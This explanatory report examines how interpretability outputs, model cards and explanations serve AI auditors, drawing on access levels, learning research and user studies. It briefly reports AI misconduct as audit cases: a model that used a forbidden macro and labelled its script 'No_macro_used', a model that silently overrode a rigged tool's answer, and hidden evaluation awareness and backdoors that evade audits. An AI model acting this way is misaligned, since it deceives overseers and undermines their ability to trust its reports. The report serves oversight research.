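# How interpretability outputs and model documentation should be delivered to people who audit or oversee AI systems

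## Who audits AI systems, what they are given, and how its usefulness is measured

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by people who then report what they found. AI oversight is the longer job of monitoring a system while it is in use. Both jobs have grown with the spread of large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and which now write code, operate software and answer questions from the public. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights set during training, and even the people who trained it cannot tell from those numbers how it will behave. Auditors and overseers therefore depend on documents about the model, explanations of its answers, and the output of tools that analyse its internal activity. How much this material helps them predict what a model will do, or find what is wrong with it,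 has to be tested, and may depend on whether they only read the material or also work with it.

### The readers and their questions

An auditor is a person, inside or outside the developer, who investigates a system and reports on it. An overseer, such as an operator, risk officer or regulator, has continuing responsibility for a system in use.

The developer's own safety staff have to decide whether a new model does anything that should delay its release, and what in its training caused that behaviour. They see the most of the system, but they are also the least independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Outside auditors ask whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. The paper uses "verification"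 for checking a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or an organisation. It reserves "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work that uses deep access to non-public information. Government bodies do some testing of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed.

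A regulator needs to know whether the evidence on file supports the company's claims, and seldom needs to know why the model gave a particular answer. An operator, such as a hospital or bank that runs a product built on someone else's model, has to answer a narrower question more often, which is whether it can rely on a particular output in the current setting.

A finding that answers one reader's question can be of little use to another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigated why an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, and traced the fault to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies. Anthropic's staff could use that explanation to fix the data, but an operator could only have watched for replies in the wrong language.

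### Documents, explanations and readings of the internals

A model card is a developer's published account of a model, including its uses, tests and limits. A system card covers the whole system around the model. The law now requires some such documents. In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, the model was told to complete a task without macros. It used a macro anyway and put a variable named `No_macro_used`, set to True, at the top of its script. An audit report records an investigation. Brundage and colleagues want these reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want the reports to state the conditions under which each finding holds, because a change to the model or the surrounding software can make a sound conclusion misleading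 within days or weeks.

An explanation accounts for a particular output or a pattern of behaviour. Feature attribution explains a single output by assigning a number to each input feature. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the difference between that output and the model's average output among the features. Suppose a credit model with two inputs gives applicants an average score of 0.50 and gives one applicant 0.30. If only her income is known, the expected score is 0.22; if only her years in the job are known, it is 0.52. SHAP averages the effect of income over the two orders in which the inputs could become known. That effect is 0.22 − 0.50 = −0.28 if income comes first and 0.30 − 0.52 = −0.22 if it comes second, so income gets −0.25. The same calculation gives years in the job +0.05, and the two add up to the difference of −0.20. The reader learns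 that income counted most against this applicant, but not what her score would be at a higher income, because the −0.25 is relative to the average score.

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, distinguish a chain of thought, which the model writes before answering, from a post-hoc explanation, which it writes when asked to justify an answer it has already given. If asked whether Aristotle used a laptop, a model might work through the dates in a chain of thought before answering no, or cite them in a post-hoc explanation. Neither text necessarily reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers also put feature attributions into sentences to compare them with a model's own rationales on the same prediction task, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

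Interpretability outputs come from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token (a word or a piece of one) on the way to its output. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and each feature usually has a short text label. In another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer is 491, but the testers have rigged the tool to return 492. The model reports 491 and does not mention the conflict. Features for "ends with 91" are active across the original problem, before any tool has run. The reader still has to interpret the list of active features, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that this is a general difficulty with sparse autoencoders.

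An activation oracle is a language model further trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to lead users towards the secret word "tree" without ever using it, and an oracle identified the word from the model's activations. Correct answers are hard to interpret, however, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone, as Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The user would then learn nothing that was not already in the transcript.

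A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in text without being given a question. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a passage of text *z*, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns *z* back into an activation *ĥ*. Training adjusts both models to minimise the squared difference ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². In the arithmetic case, the passages suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that figure instead of the tool's. However, the training objective does not require the text to be true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input at a substantial rate. They advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens than to any single detail.

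### What different kinds of access allow

An auditor's access determines which materials she can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines four kinds of access. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs, which is enough to collect a model's written explanations and run some forms of feature attribution. White-box access lets her inspect the weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output) and fine-tune the model, or train it further. Grey-box access lies between these two; an auditor might see some activations, or the probabilities of possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. A model card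 belongs in this last category, but it is less informative than full records of training and testing.

One argument against purely black-box audits is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can miss failures such as backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only on a particular trigger. A finite set of queries can reveal failures without ruling out others. Another argument is that auditors cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

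White-box methods can help with several of these problems. Gradients guide the search for inputs that make the model fail, and fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Analyzing the internals might also provide evidence that a model lacks a particular flaw. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had identified as conservative or liberal, an auditor would have better grounds for expecting the model not to pander on politics than sample conversations could provide.

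The argument for giving auditors more than black-box access is stronger for attacks and fine-tuning, which have a record of finding failures, than for interpretability. Casper and colleagues call the methods for reading internals imperfect and say that analyzing large models thoroughly remains an open challenge. A classifier may also find no distinction because it is the wrong classifier. Attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 through white-box work on open models, then transferred them to the closed ones. An auditor with only black-box access can use the same method if a similar open model exists.

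Developers worry that wider access will leak their models. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run analyses through interfaces that don't release the weights, having them work on-site as nuclear inspectors do, and binding them to confidentiality as financial auditors are. In early 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits were mainly black-box. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, with auditors getting more access and relying less on the company's word at each higher level. Level 1 is the best current practice. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

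Access settles which techniques an auditor can run. Whether she finds more by running them is a separate matter.

### Passive reading, interactive use and active construction

Readers can receive the same material in different ways. In passive reading, they receive a finished explanation or document. In the arithmetic case, that might be one sentence in a report: "The model had computed 491 beforehand and ignored the tool."

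In interactive use, the auditor chooses what to look at or changes an input, and the tool still supplies the explanation. The paper on natural-language autoencoders has a viewer like this, where a reader clicks on a token in a transcript to see the description of the activation there.

Active construction means forming one's own explanation by stating a hypothesis, predicting an outcome or designing a test. An auditor might hypothesize that the model reports its own answer whenever it can do the arithmetic unaided. She would then predict that it will repeat the rigged figure when a multiplication is too hard for it, and could test that. Interactive use does not require this, because an auditor can adjust sliders on a screen and still leave the explanation entirely to the tool.

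### What counts as help

Researchers measure the usefulness of an explanation in several ways, which do not always agree.

| Measure | What the reader does | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output on a new input | Against the actual output |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predicts how the output will change after a stated edit to the input | Against the output after the edit |
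| Error detection | Identifies where the model goes wrong | Against known errors or weak regions |
| Audit success | Searches for a hidden behaviour | Against the behaviour the organisers planted |
| False alarms | Flags cases as faulty or suspicious | By the share of sound cases flagged |
| Self-rated understanding | Rates her own grasp of the model | No outside check |

The first two go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), though in its counterfactual task people had to say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a desired output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used the version that is now usual, in which people see an altered input and predict the model's output.

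Some explanations have no bearing on the new input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) had people judge whether an explanation entailed an answer to the new question, and excluded the question if it did not. "Precision" is the share of the remaining questions on which the inferred answer matched the model's. An explanation could score well on precision while covering very few questions, so the paper also measured generality.

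To measure error detection, researchers need a model whose weaknesses they know. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared a model trained on a reduced dataset with one trained on the full data, and scored participants on whether they could pick out the ranges where the two diverged most. Researchers measure audit success with auditing games, in which the organisers train a behaviour into a model and the auditors have to discover it. The auditor is often an investigator agent, an AI agent with a given set of tools, and its success does not show that a person with the same tools would succeed.

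False alarms matter most to people who screen a system every day. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for unspoken evaluation awareness, meaning internal signs that a model represents its situation as a test. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description at any of them indicated such awareness. Among 50 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, they flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. At that rate, an operator who screened 10,000 conversations a day would have 400 to check by hand. With only 50 transcripts, though, the true rate could plausibly be under 1% or over 10%.

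### Counterfactual simulation, worked through

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study with AI agents as the readers, provide an example small enough to follow in full. A user asks Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script of about 50 lines. The script contains this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
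}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. `Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and the function multiplies it by 10, rounds down and adds 2. Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9. The researchers sampled 30 responses, and 26 made this mistake.

A reader who has seen only the transcript and blames the mistake on weak arithmetic will predict that renaming the parameters `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` won't move the error rate by 30 percentage points or more, because the arithmetic stays the same. When the researchers made that change and no other, the error rate fell from 87% to 3% (1 response out of 30).

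From a useful explanation, the reader would have learned that Gemma takes the range from the parameter names instead of tracing the calculation. She could then have predicted the effect of the renaming. She could also have predicted that `upper` and `lower` would still trigger the error and that `multiplier` and `offset` would suppress it, and the experiments confirmed both. An overseer of a coding assistant could also check functions whose parameter names suggest something the code does not do. The explanation "The model made an arithmetic slip" sounds reasonable but leads to the wrong prediction. A list of active features such as "random numbers" and "maximum value" (an invented list) would include the relevant feature, but the reader would have to guess that it caused the error.

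Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can query Gemma could simply run the edit. They regard the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check so directly, such as whether unspoken evaluation awareness drove a model's behaviour.

### Uplift, and why ratings cannot replace it

One yes-or-no question proves little, since a coin would get it right half the time. Researchers therefore ask many, include edits that make no difference, and compute:

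**uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it**

If readers answer 60% of the questions correctly from the transcript alone and 75% with the explanation, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A negative uplift means the explanation made readers less accurate. The subtraction is needed because readers often do well without the explanation, so a high score with it can look like a success even when the explanation added little. On one type of question in Hong and Roth's study, where the edit changed a word such as "all" to "some", people predicted GPT-4's answers with 82% accuracy before they saw any explanation and 84% afterwards, an uplift of only 2 points.

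Asking readers whether they feel they understand the model takes much less effort than testing whether they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding explanations to visualisations raised 128 participants' ratings of their own understanding by about 0.35 points and their trust by about 0.26. Explanations with errors might have had a similar effect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how much of the explanation was correct. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness, 40% still agreed, and at 55%, 37% did, although their accuracy at forward simulation had fallen more steeply. The five self-rating items correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with forward-simulation accuracy (0.24 at most). Similarly, the literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found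 that perceived explainability is closely related to trust but only modestly related to accuracy on the task.

Ratings may still indicate whether auditors will use a tool, but they are a poor guide to whether auditors should use it. The 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's study rated their confidence at 3.21 out of 5 without explanations and 4.38 with them, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could be due to chance. Some had predicted the model's answer correctly but changed their minds after reading a plausible explanation. This is a case of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output or explanation when it is wrong or, as in this case, drawing more from it than it supports. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous, but the comparison did not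 determine the model's next answer.

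## What the psychology of learning predicts about reading and constructing explanations

Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading a model's explanations, but hardly more accurate. Teachers see a similar problem when students read a clear chapter, feel they understand it, and then fail the exercises. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s, and their work is a major source of the idea that people learn more by building an explanation than by reading one. Their participants were mostly school pupils and undergraduates learning subjects such as physics, biology and statistics.

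### The self-explanation effect

*The content of physics self-explanations* defines a self-explanation as a comment on a line of study material that adds relevant information the line did not contain, so a paraphrase does not count. For example, a student explains something to herself when she reads that a body remains at rest and thinks "so the forces on it must cancel out."

In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked eight students to think aloud while studying three worked examples from a physics textbook. The students had already studied the earlier chapters until they could answer questions on them. After the examples, they were given 19 problems to solve. The four best solvers averaged 82% and the four weakest 46%. While studying, the best solvers had produced an average of 15.9 explanations per example, compared with 4.3 for the weakest. Before seeing the examples,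 both groups could state the same average number of components of Newton's laws, 5.5 out of 12.

The weaker students also seldom noticed that they were lost. They said they did not understand something about once per example, compared with nine times for the stronger students. One example treated the knot joining three strings as "the body", a choice on which the rest of the solution depends. Three of the four stronger students said they did not understand this choice, but none of the weaker students said so. An auditor's lack of questions about a report is therefore poor evidence that she has understood it.

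The study could not show that explaining caused the better scores, because it had only eight students and grouped them by their results. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) prompted students to explain. Fourteen eighth-graders explained each sentence of a passage on the circulatory system as they read, while ten others read the passage twice so that both groups spent roughly the same time. The prompted students improved more from the first test to the second. All of those who explained the most arrived at a correct picture of the circulation, while many of the other students did not.

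The paper also examined why reading alone falls short. The passage described the valves in the veins but didn't explain why the pulmonary vein has none, so the reader had to work that out. Chi and colleagues thought it hopeless to fill every such gap because the text would become absurdly long. Similarly, a model card can list test results and intended uses, but it can hardly spell out what each result implies for each use.

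In 2018 Kiran Bisra and her team at Simon Fraser University combined 64 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. Prompting learners to explain the material to themselves raised learning outcomes by 0.55 standard deviations on average, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of the unprompted ones. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists a larger effect for people studying text (0.79) than for people studying worked examples (0.36). Prompts to anticipate what comes next, which resemble forward simulation, had the largest effect (1.37), but that figure comes from a single study.

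Most auditors will have some explanation in front of them, so it matters whether they would learn more by constructing their own. The evidence on this is weaker. Early studies compared self-explaining with no explanation, and LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* notes that learners might have done just as well if they had been given the same content. Its own preliminary results favoured self-explaining. Bisra's team also found self-explanation more effective than an instructor's explanation, according to ZME Science (2018). However, an earlier meta-analysis by Wittwer and Renkl (2010) found that supplying explanations had no effect across six studies in which the comparison group had to self-explain.

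The benefit of self-explanation may also fade. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) reports small to moderate gains on immediate tests but much less evidence of gains after a delay or in ordinary classrooms. Ryan and Koppenhofer (2022) found that self-explaining helped students acquire statistical knowledge but not retain it. This might matter little to an auditor who uses what she learns the same week, but it matters more to an overseer who learns about a failure in January and first encounters it in June.

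### Degrees of engagement

Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie's ICAP framework (2014) sorts learners by what they visibly do with the material. Passive learners only receive it, for instance by reading silently. Active learners handle it without adding anything, for instance by underlining or copying out a sentence. Constructive learners produce something the material did not contain, such as an explanation or a prediction. Interactive learners do this with a partner, each responding to what the other contributes. Chi and Wylie predicted that learning increases at each step from passive to interactive.

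ICAP's use of "interactive" can mislead people who design audit tools. An auditor who clicks through the tokens in a transcript to see their descriptions is using the tool interactively, but in ICAP's terms she is only active. She becomes constructive when she suggests a reason why the model reported 491 instead of the tool's figure. Two auditors who challenge each other's suggestions would reach the interactive level. Older studies of group work in mathematics and computing give some support for this ordering. Chi and colleagues cite Noreen Webb's review of 19 studies, in which students who gave elaborate explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving them had few significant benefits. But this may be because more able students do more of the explaining.

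The content of a supplied explanation matters too. In *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), trained explainers taught 104 students a board game without the game present. Some explainers concentrated on the pieces and rules, some on strategy and purpose, and others connected the two. Students who heard the connected version were better at applying what they knew, but no better at factual comprehension. The effect was small, and the students, unlike readers of a report, could talk with their explainer.

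### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and locks, write out step by step how some of them worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell, but they fell less when people recounted the plot of a film or described a procedure instead, which suggests that people were overconfident mainly about mechanisms and not about their knowledge in general.

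Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, warn that giving people more explanatory material about an AI system may persuade them that it is trustworthy without improving their understanding of it. An easy precaution, based on Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, is to have auditors write out the mechanism behind a finding before they sign it off. This would expose missing steps, though a complete but false account could still pass.

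### Why help for novices can hinder experts

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that guidance which helps novices can be useless or harmful to people who know more. The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few items in working memory at once. Someone who knows a subject, however, can treat several connected facts as one item.

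Cognitive load theory divides the demands on working memory into intrinsic load, which is the difficulty of the material given what a person already knows, germane load, which is effort that produces learning, and extraneous load, which is effort that does not. A novice who constructs an explanation must find the relevant facts and combine them at the same time, which may be more than she can manage. With a worked example, she does not have to search for the facts. An expert can already produce the steps, so reading the example takes effort without helping her.

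Leppink, Broers and colleagues (2011), in *Self-explanation in the domain of statistics*, tested this with first-year psychology and health-science students who had not yet taken a university statistics course. They recruited 130 and analysed the results of 105, after timetable changes forced 25 to withdraw. A test of statistical reasoning divided the students into a lower and a higher group. Everyone read a four-page text and spent the rest of an hour on the part about sampling distributions, in one of four ways:

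- Some reread the text until the hour was up.
- Some answered nine open questions about it.
- Some received the same questions and then had to combine their answers into arguments for or against three statements.
- Some studied the finished arguments as worked examples.

One statement was that a random sample from a population with a mean of 10 will also have a mean of 10. This is false because the sample mean varies from one sample to the next, and only its expected value is 10. Students in the argument group had to work this out from their own answers about expected values and variation, while students given worked examples read the full reasoning.

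The students then took a test of conceptual understanding, with these average scores out of 10:

| Method | Lower prior knowledge | Higher prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 4.83 | 5.42 |
| Answering questions | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| Answering questions and forming arguments | 4.64 | 6.79 |
| Studying worked examples | 6.00 | 5.85 |

Students with less prior knowledge did best with worked examples and worst when they had to form their own arguments. Students with more prior knowledge did best when they formed arguments. Answering questions without combining the answers did not help them, which is a reason to doubt that an audit checklist of separate questions would make an experienced auditor think harder. On simple knowledge of definitions, the students with more prior knowledge scored about a point higher, and the method made no clear difference.

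These results are only modest evidence for the reversal. Each cell of the table represents just 12 to 14 students, and the higher group did only 0.94 points better with arguments than with worked examples, a difference that could be due to chance. The "experts" were themselves beginners who had scored above the median on a short test.

The load explanation has less support than the test scores themselves. Leppink and colleagues asked students to rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale, a common method in this field. They expected the lower group to report more effort while studying, but it did not. A single rating also cannot separate germane from extraneous load, so the researchers used the test results to infer the type of load. That makes the explanation hard to refute, because effort counts as germane wherever scores went up. They acknowledge that subjective ratings are often insensitive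 to real changes in load, and they regard performance as better evidence. The objection applies to any study that relies on such ratings, but it does not cast doubt on the differences in test scores.

Another weakness is that students with more prior knowledge may also differ from the rest in ability or interest. An experiment avoided this by randomly assigning 93 students to either a plain introduction to statistical methods or one with added examples and illustrations, which made the second group relative "experts". Within each group, some students then used a statistics program with explanations and others used it without them. The reversal appeared on questions that required students to apply their knowledge to new cases (transfer), but not on questions about what they had seen (retention).

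In one transfer question, participants were given a model in which each cup of coffee adds 4.56 points to a person's performance, and had to predict the score after two cups for someone who scores 70 after one (74.56). Forward simulation requires the same kind of prediction, so the transfer result is the more relevant one for auditors. But the experiment's experts had only read a better introduction, which is much less preparation than years of practice.

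### The Self-Explanation Scorecard

In 2019, Gary Klein and colleagues applied these ideas to AI with the Self-Explanation Scorecard, which ranks systems by how much they give users to build their own explanations from. Mueller and colleagues describe its eight levels. A system at the lowest level offers no explanation. The next three levels add the features the system responded to, examples of its successes, and a general description of how it works. The top four add its decision rules or other signs of its reasoning, examples of its failures, comparisons such as what it would have done if one factor had changed, and finally diagnoses of why it failed.

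A sparse autoencoder's list of active features would rank near the bottom of this scale. Mueller and colleagues say that surface features alone show little about how an AI works, but can be useful alongside examples of success and failure. Renaming the parameters in Gemma's script produced a comparison, and explaining why the error disappeared was a diagnosis.

The ranking is a rough guide. Its developers do not claim that a higher level will always work better, and they want designers to test explanations on the intended users at their actual work. The top level also includes both a written diagnosis and tools for users to provoke failures and diagnose them on their own. Based on Leppink and colleagues' results on expertise reversal, novices should get the written diagnosis and experts the tools.

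Most people who read an explanation also do some explaining themselves. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) observe that experiments tacitly leave participants to explain the system to themselves. A participant who reads an explanation and must then predict the AI's next output has a reason to form a theory of how the system works, even if nobody asks for one. Experiments that compare reading explanations with constructing them may therefore understate the difference in their effects.

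### Predictions for auditors

Applied to audits, the research yields four predictions, which experiments with explanations of AI systems have begun to test:

| | Reads a finished explanation | Constructs her own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | Gains most, if the explanation sets out the reasoning step by step, but may overrate her understanding | Gains little without guidance, and may do worse than if she had only read |
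| **Expert** | Gains little, and may spend effort on what she already knows | Gains most, mainly in applying her knowledge to new cases |

The novice row has somewhat better support than the expert row, because the studies behind the table included many novices and hardly any experts in the ordinary sense. Expertise also depends on the subject. A bank examiner with 20 years' experience may know credit risk thoroughly but be a novice about language models, and a machine-learning engineer may be the reverse. For the same audit, the examiner might need a worked example of interpreting activations, and the engineer might need one of applying a lending rule. Neither has much prior knowledge of how a newly trained model behaves.

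### Where auditors differ from students

Students learn material whose right answers someone already knows. The physics examples were correct, and the statistics text contained what the students needed to judge each statement. In the 1989 study, the experimenters had also corrected students' answers on the earlier chapters until the students got them right. An auditor may be looking for behaviour that nobody has described, using unreliable materials such as a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions or a model's account of its own answer. Explaining a false statement to herself may only make her more attached to it. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found larger immediate gains when learners had help producing good explanations, but it is unclear who could give an auditor that help when no one knows the answer.

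She does have one source of correction, the model itself. She can predict what it will do and then test the prediction. Testing is therefore a more important part of active construction for auditors than for students, who can rely on a textbook or a teacher.

A test helps an auditor choose between explanations only if they predict different results. Suppose she believes that Gemma got the range wrong because it is bad at arithmetic. She predicts that the error will survive if she renames `max` and `min` to `upper` and `lower`, and it does. But her explanation is wrong, and the error survived because the new names suggest the same false range as the old ones. Only a neutral pair such as `a` and `b` would have exposed her mistake, and she has little reason to try it unless she already suspects that names matter. An expert is probably more likely to think of that explanation. A worked example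 could show a novice how to choose a test that separates two explanations, even when nobody can tell her which is right.

It is harder to detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested but doesn't say so, because an auditor who removes the signs of testing from a prompt cannot be sure she has found them all. Research on learning gives her little reason to trust an explanation more just because she built it herself.

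Explaining material to oneself also takes time. The stronger physics students spent 13 minutes on each example and the weaker ones about seven. An auditor with thousands of transcripts cannot explain each one to herself, and the failure she is looking for may be in one she never opens. Educational experiments give people the material to study, so they cannot show whether constructing explanations helps anyone decide what to examine.

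## Experiments in which people read explanations

In most experiments on AI explanations, participants only read the explanation, and researchers then check whether they can predict the model's outputs or make better decisions about the model. The participants are mostly students and paid online workers, so the results may not hold for professional auditors. Experiments from 2020 to 2024 mainly used explanations of small models that sort inputs into two classes. Work from 2025 and 2026 also covers explanations written by language models and provides some evidence on whether people read what they receive.

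### Isolating the effect of an explanation

A person can often predict a model's output without understanding the model. If a model classifies 81% of film reviews correctly, a reader who ignores the model and judges each review herself will agree with it most of the time. Some explanations also reveal the model's answer by displaying its predicted probability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used a design that blocks both shortcuts. Its participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses.

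In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so a student who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the output for an altered input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Half of the alterations changed the output. In the second round, students were seeing everything for the second time, so practice alone might have raised their scores a little.

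One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input and shows the weights of the five most important features.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model will very probably keep its output.
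- A prototype explanation shows the stored example that the model treats as most similar to the input.
- A decision-boundary explanation changes the input step by step until the output flips.
- A composite explanation combines the other four.

Without explanations, students correctly predicted the review model's output 63% of the time and the income model's output 71% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed when they had explanations. The first two columns split the answers by type of data, and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

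| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance would produce about one such result on average even if no explanation had any effect. But the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain.

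The prototype result is also of limited use to auditors. The method replaces the original model with a new one that classifies inputs by their similarity to stored examples, but auditors usually have to examine the model that the developer built.

### Explanations designed to reveal the answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether readers gained so little because the explanations were poor, using explanations constructed to nearly reveal the answer. The participants had experience with machine learning and worked with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output.

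In one task, participants compared two models for detecting trains and buses. The researchers had trained one on mislabelled images, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which model would do better, mostly on individual images. In the other task, they predicted whether a model would change its answer after the researchers blurred part of the image. Some participants had saliency maps from two standard methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. Others had "oracle" maps, which the researchers drew according to simple rules so that most images with the same right answer had the same pattern of highlighting.

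Participants without maps picked the better model 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for those who had oracle maps throughout. In the blurring task, the figures were 56.9% and 68.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study was too small to establish gains of 8 or 11 points, which would be useful if real, because each average had a margin of error of around 10 points.

Participants who had the SmoothGrad maps only while studying the examples picked the better model 80.0% of the time, and those who also had them during the test did so 48.9% of the time. The first result was higher than with no maps and the second was lower, but neither difference met the study's strict significance threshold of p = 0.0083. The drop came close (p = 0.010), and the gain was further from the threshold.

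Participants' accounts suggest why maps might do harm during a test. When maps came only with the examples, 39% of participants said they matched new images to similar ones they had studied. When maps also came with the test images, 6% said so, and 17% described only reading the maps. Having an explanation for each image may have discouraged participants from looking for a pattern across images. Participants interpreted even the oracle maps in widely different ways, despite the maps' simple rules.

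### Where reading helped

*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) reports the clearest gains from reading explanations. The study divided 112 US online workers into four groups. Everyone estimated whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year, saw a model's prediction and could then revise the estimate. The first group saw only the prediction. The second also saw the model's confidence, and the third saw both of these and the model's overall success rates. The fourth saw all of this and two SHAP plots, one explaining the prediction for that person and one showing each feature's average influence.

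After 28 cases, participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about the model. The group with SHAP plots did better than the predictions-only group at naming the most and least influential features, choosing which change to a person's details would alter the prediction, and predicting the model's output. Participants had to infer the answers to the last two kinds of question because the plots did not show them directly.

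In one question, participants had to identify the feature the model had relied on most for a particular person. In the group with plots, 64% answered correctly, and in the other three groups nobody did. Random guessing would have produced some correct answers, so people without plots probably shared a plausible but wrong idea of what the model relied on.

The researchers tested each skill with only one or two questions. The group with plots also had a lesson on reading them, then a three-question quiz, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than two answers right. The other groups had no such quiz, so part of the advantage may come from the teaching or the selection.

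The plots did not help participants recognise when the model's prediction was wrong, which is often what an auditor most needs to know. Papantonis and Belle think this was because everyone had practised that skill during the main task. It may also be because a plot shows what the model relied on, but not whether the result is correct. When the participant and the model were both confident, people with plots became less accurate after seeing the model's advice. Papantonis and Belle suggest that participants may have relied too much on the model or had too much information to keep track of, and they cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) on the second problem.

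The SHAP study used the same census data as the 2020 experiment in which LIME helped students predict the income model's output. The shared data may explain why explanations based on feature weights worked in both. Every census record includes education and working hours, so readers can apply what they learn about one person to the next. But a word that strongly affects the model's prediction for one film review may never appear in another. Language models are more like the review model in this respect, because their inputs have no fixed list of features.

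### People and AI judges

In Hong and Roth's January 2026 study, 28 volunteers read language models' own explanations of their answers. The explanations raised the volunteers' prediction accuracy by only 2 percentage points, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. When two language models did a similar task as "judges", accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. The judges gained about as much from a chain of thought as from a post-hoc explanation.

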